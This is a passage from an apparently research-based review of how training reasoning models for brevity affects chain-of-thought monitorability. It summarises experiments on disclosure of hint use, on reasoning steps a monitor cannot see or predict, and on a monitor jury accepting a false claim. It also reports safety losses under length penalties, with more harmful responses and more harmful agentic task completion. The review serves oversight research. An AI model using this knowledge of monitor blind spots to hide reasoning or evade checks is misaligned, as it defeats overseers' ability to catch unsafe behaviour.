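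Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of which steps survive. They stopped traces at successive points, let the model continue from each one many times, and looked for passages that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA, 29.0% of passages in the original model's traces had such an effect, compared with 26.4% in the compressed model's, although the average trace had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24.

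If training had removed only passages that didn't affect the answer, the influential passages would now make up about 85% of the trace. Their share barely changed, which suggests that compression cut both kinds of passage in similar proportions. This comparison is rough because the compressed model writes new traces and may merge several steps into one sentence. The confidence intervals also overlap.

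Only 41.9% of the original traces and 37.4% of the compressed ones contained at least one influential passage. A model that can answer a question without its trace will produce many steps that don't affect the answer, and training it to be brief doesn't seem to concentrate the trace on the steps that do.

### Why both results can be right

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that monitorability mostly survived, while Anwar and colleagues found that it fell in every comparison. The results differ mainly because the studies measured different things. A model can admit in one sentence that a cue influenced its answer, but full coverage requires it to write out every step that leads to the answer.

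The knee trace's 17-token disclosure would take up 2.5% of a 681-token trace and 7% of a 230-token trace, so it fits easily in either. A derivation that needs 400 tokens fits only in the longer trace. The shorter one must omit or merge steps, which will lower its coverage grade even if the disclosure is intact.

A trace can still get full marks for coverage when it no longer discloses cues. Anwar's compressed model might disclose cues as often as before, or less often, and we can't tell which from its coverage scores. Similarly, Lewis-Lim's shortened traces might have gaps in their medical reasoning that a test for cues would not detect.

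A monitor can misjudge even a complete trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* describes a jury of three OpenAI models that assessed another model's analyses of software vulnerabilities. The jury had the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It graded 42% of one DeepSeek model's analyses correctly, while marking every analysis "correct" would have been right for 53%.

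In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was false because the functions involved all stop at the same null character, but the jury accepted it unanimously. The trace stated the mistake openly and the monitor wasn't capable enough to recognise it, so restoring the trace's full length wouldn't help with this kind of failure.

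### Longer traces at higher reasoning effort

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI provide the broadest evidence on length. They ran several reasoning models at different effort settings, which control how long a model thinks, and had GPT-5 Thinking monitor the traces. Across their whole set of tests, monitorability tended to increase with trace length. It was generally quite low when monitors could see only short traces or only the model's actions.

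The effort setting changes the length of the trace without further training, so the result is closer to what prompting or a token budget would show than to a result from a model trained on short traces. It also doesn't isolate the effect of length, since a model at low effort reasons less and there may be less for the trace to include.

Traces of similar length from different models weren't equally easy to monitor. On the tests without tools, OpenAI's o3-mini best combined high monitorability with short traces, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest of the models tested. This fits Lewis-Lim's finding that absolute token count is a poor guide when comparing models.

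Guan and colleagues suggest that instead of running a large model at low effort, a developer can run a smaller model at higher effort and get similar performance with traces that are easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power overall, and they call this extra computing power a "monitorability tax". A developer who shortens traces to save money would give up some of those savings for better monitoring.

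They also found that monitoring improved substantially in many tests when they asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in response. With a brief model, a developer could ask such questions only about suspicious answers and keep most traces short. These experiments didn't address whether a model trained to be brief would answer them informatively.

### A small test in which disclosure increased

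In one informal experiment, a length penalty made models disclose their use of hints more often. During a two-week research sprint, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on maths with a penalty on the length of correct responses. They then added hints to about 5,000 general-knowledge questions. As traces became shorter, the models more often attributed their answer to the hint in the traces where they had switched to the hinted option.

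The increase was only partly due to short traces disclosing more in general. When the researchers compared traces of equal length, the trained model's traces still disclosed more. For the strongest penalty they tested in this comparison, about 59% of the increase remained after they adjusted for length. They had no convincing explanation for it.

Whether disclosure rose or fell depended on how it was defined. An earlier study searched for words such as "professor" and found that disclosure fell under a length penalty. The two researchers instead had a language model judge whether the trace stated that the answer depended on the hint, and by that standard disclosure rose even in the earlier study's models. A word search counts a trace as a disclosure even if it mentions the professor and then claims independent reasoning, but such a trace doesn't show a monitor that the hint changed the answer.

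The same training also encouraged shortcuts. The original Qwen3-4B, when asked to count spelling mistakes in a text of 2,500 tokens, checked it word by word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked the text only paragraph by paragraph. A monitor could see that shortcut in the trace. In a programming task, however, a more heavily compressed model left out parts of the code it was supposed to copy, and a language model reading the trace couldn't predict the omissions.

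The experiment used small models, its result is unreviewed, and its tests of hints didn't measure how often a monitor would raise false alarms. It does agree with Lewis-Lim's experiment on one point, that a large cut in reasoning length needn't reduce the rate of disclosure.

### Safety, hallucination and other languages

A monitor's workload also depends on how often the model misbehaves. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng and colleagues compared models trained to reason briefly with their originals on three kinds of test. The first measures how often the model responds safely to harmful requests. The second measures how often its response states that a question can't be answered from the accompanying text. The third tests knowledge in 29 languages.

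They classify L1 as distillation, but it uses reinforcement learning. The next table therefore groups L1 with the reinforcement learning methods. It lists TokenSkip with the supervised methods because the original TokenSkip is supervised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has its own group because it trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. All changes are in percentage points, and the last column gives average trace lengths on the harmful requests.

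| Kind of training | Method and model | Safe responses | Admitting no answer | Multilingual accuracy | Tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | L1-Exact, Qwen3-8B | −10.0 | +3.2 | +2.3 | 682, 553 |
| | L1-Max, Qwen3-8B | −10.8 | +0.4 | +1.3 | 682, 505 |
| | L1-Exact, DeepSeek 7B | −1.5 | −3.8 | +4.2 | 738, 633 |
| | L1-Exact, DeepScaleR 1.5B | −1.2 | −16.4 | −0.5 | 655, 643 |
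| | Thinkless, DeepSeek 1.5B | −3.0 | −16.8 | −0.8 | 552, 769 |
| Supervised | TokenSkip, Qwen3-8B | −3.5 | −0.8 | −5.6 | 682, 500 |
| | VeriThinker, DeepSeek 7B | −1.0 | +2.6 | −10.2 | 738, 633 |
| Preference pairs | DPO, Qwen3-8B | −3.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 682, 648 |

Two models allow a direct comparison between supervised methods and reinforcement learning. On both, L1, which uses reinforcement learning, improved multilingual accuracy, while the supervised method reduced it. On Qwen3-8B, L1 damaged safety much more than TokenSkip, a supervised method, did. L1 also raised the rate at which the model completed harmful tasks as an agent from 55.5% to 61.7%, while TokenSkip left it about the same. The comparison covers only one or two methods of each kind, so these differences may come from the particular methods or their training data.

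With 400 harmful requests, L1-Exact's 10-point drop means 40 more unsafe responses. TokenSkip's 3.5 points amount to only 14 responses, which could be chance.

Shorter traces don't seem to be the direct cause of the losses. TokenSkip shortened Qwen3-8B's traces on harmful requests more than either version of L1 did, but reduced safety less. Thinkless made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces longer on all three tests, yet the model became much worse at flagging unanswerable questions.

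Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training for brevity may partly overwrite what the model learned in safety training, or it may remove text in which the model would have thought about possible harm. The Thinkless result fits the first explanation better, although both could be true for L1.

L1-Exact raised the share of unsafe responses on Qwen3-8B from 31.2% to 41.2%. A monitor that caught the same proportion of unsafe responses as before would miss about a third more of them.

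Zeng and colleagues also tried to shorten traces with less damage. They took human and AI preference data, kept the pairs in which the better response was also shorter, and used DPO to train Qwen3-8B on them. Its traces on GSM8K and MATH-500 became 19.3% shorter with no loss of accuracy. Its safety score fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10 for L1, and the other two scores stayed within a point of the original.

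The smaller losses may partly reflect weaker compression. DPO shortened traces by 5% on the harmful requests, compared with 19% for L1-Exact. DPO lengthened traces by 4.5% and 6.7% on two years of AIME problems, where traces are longest and savings would matter most.
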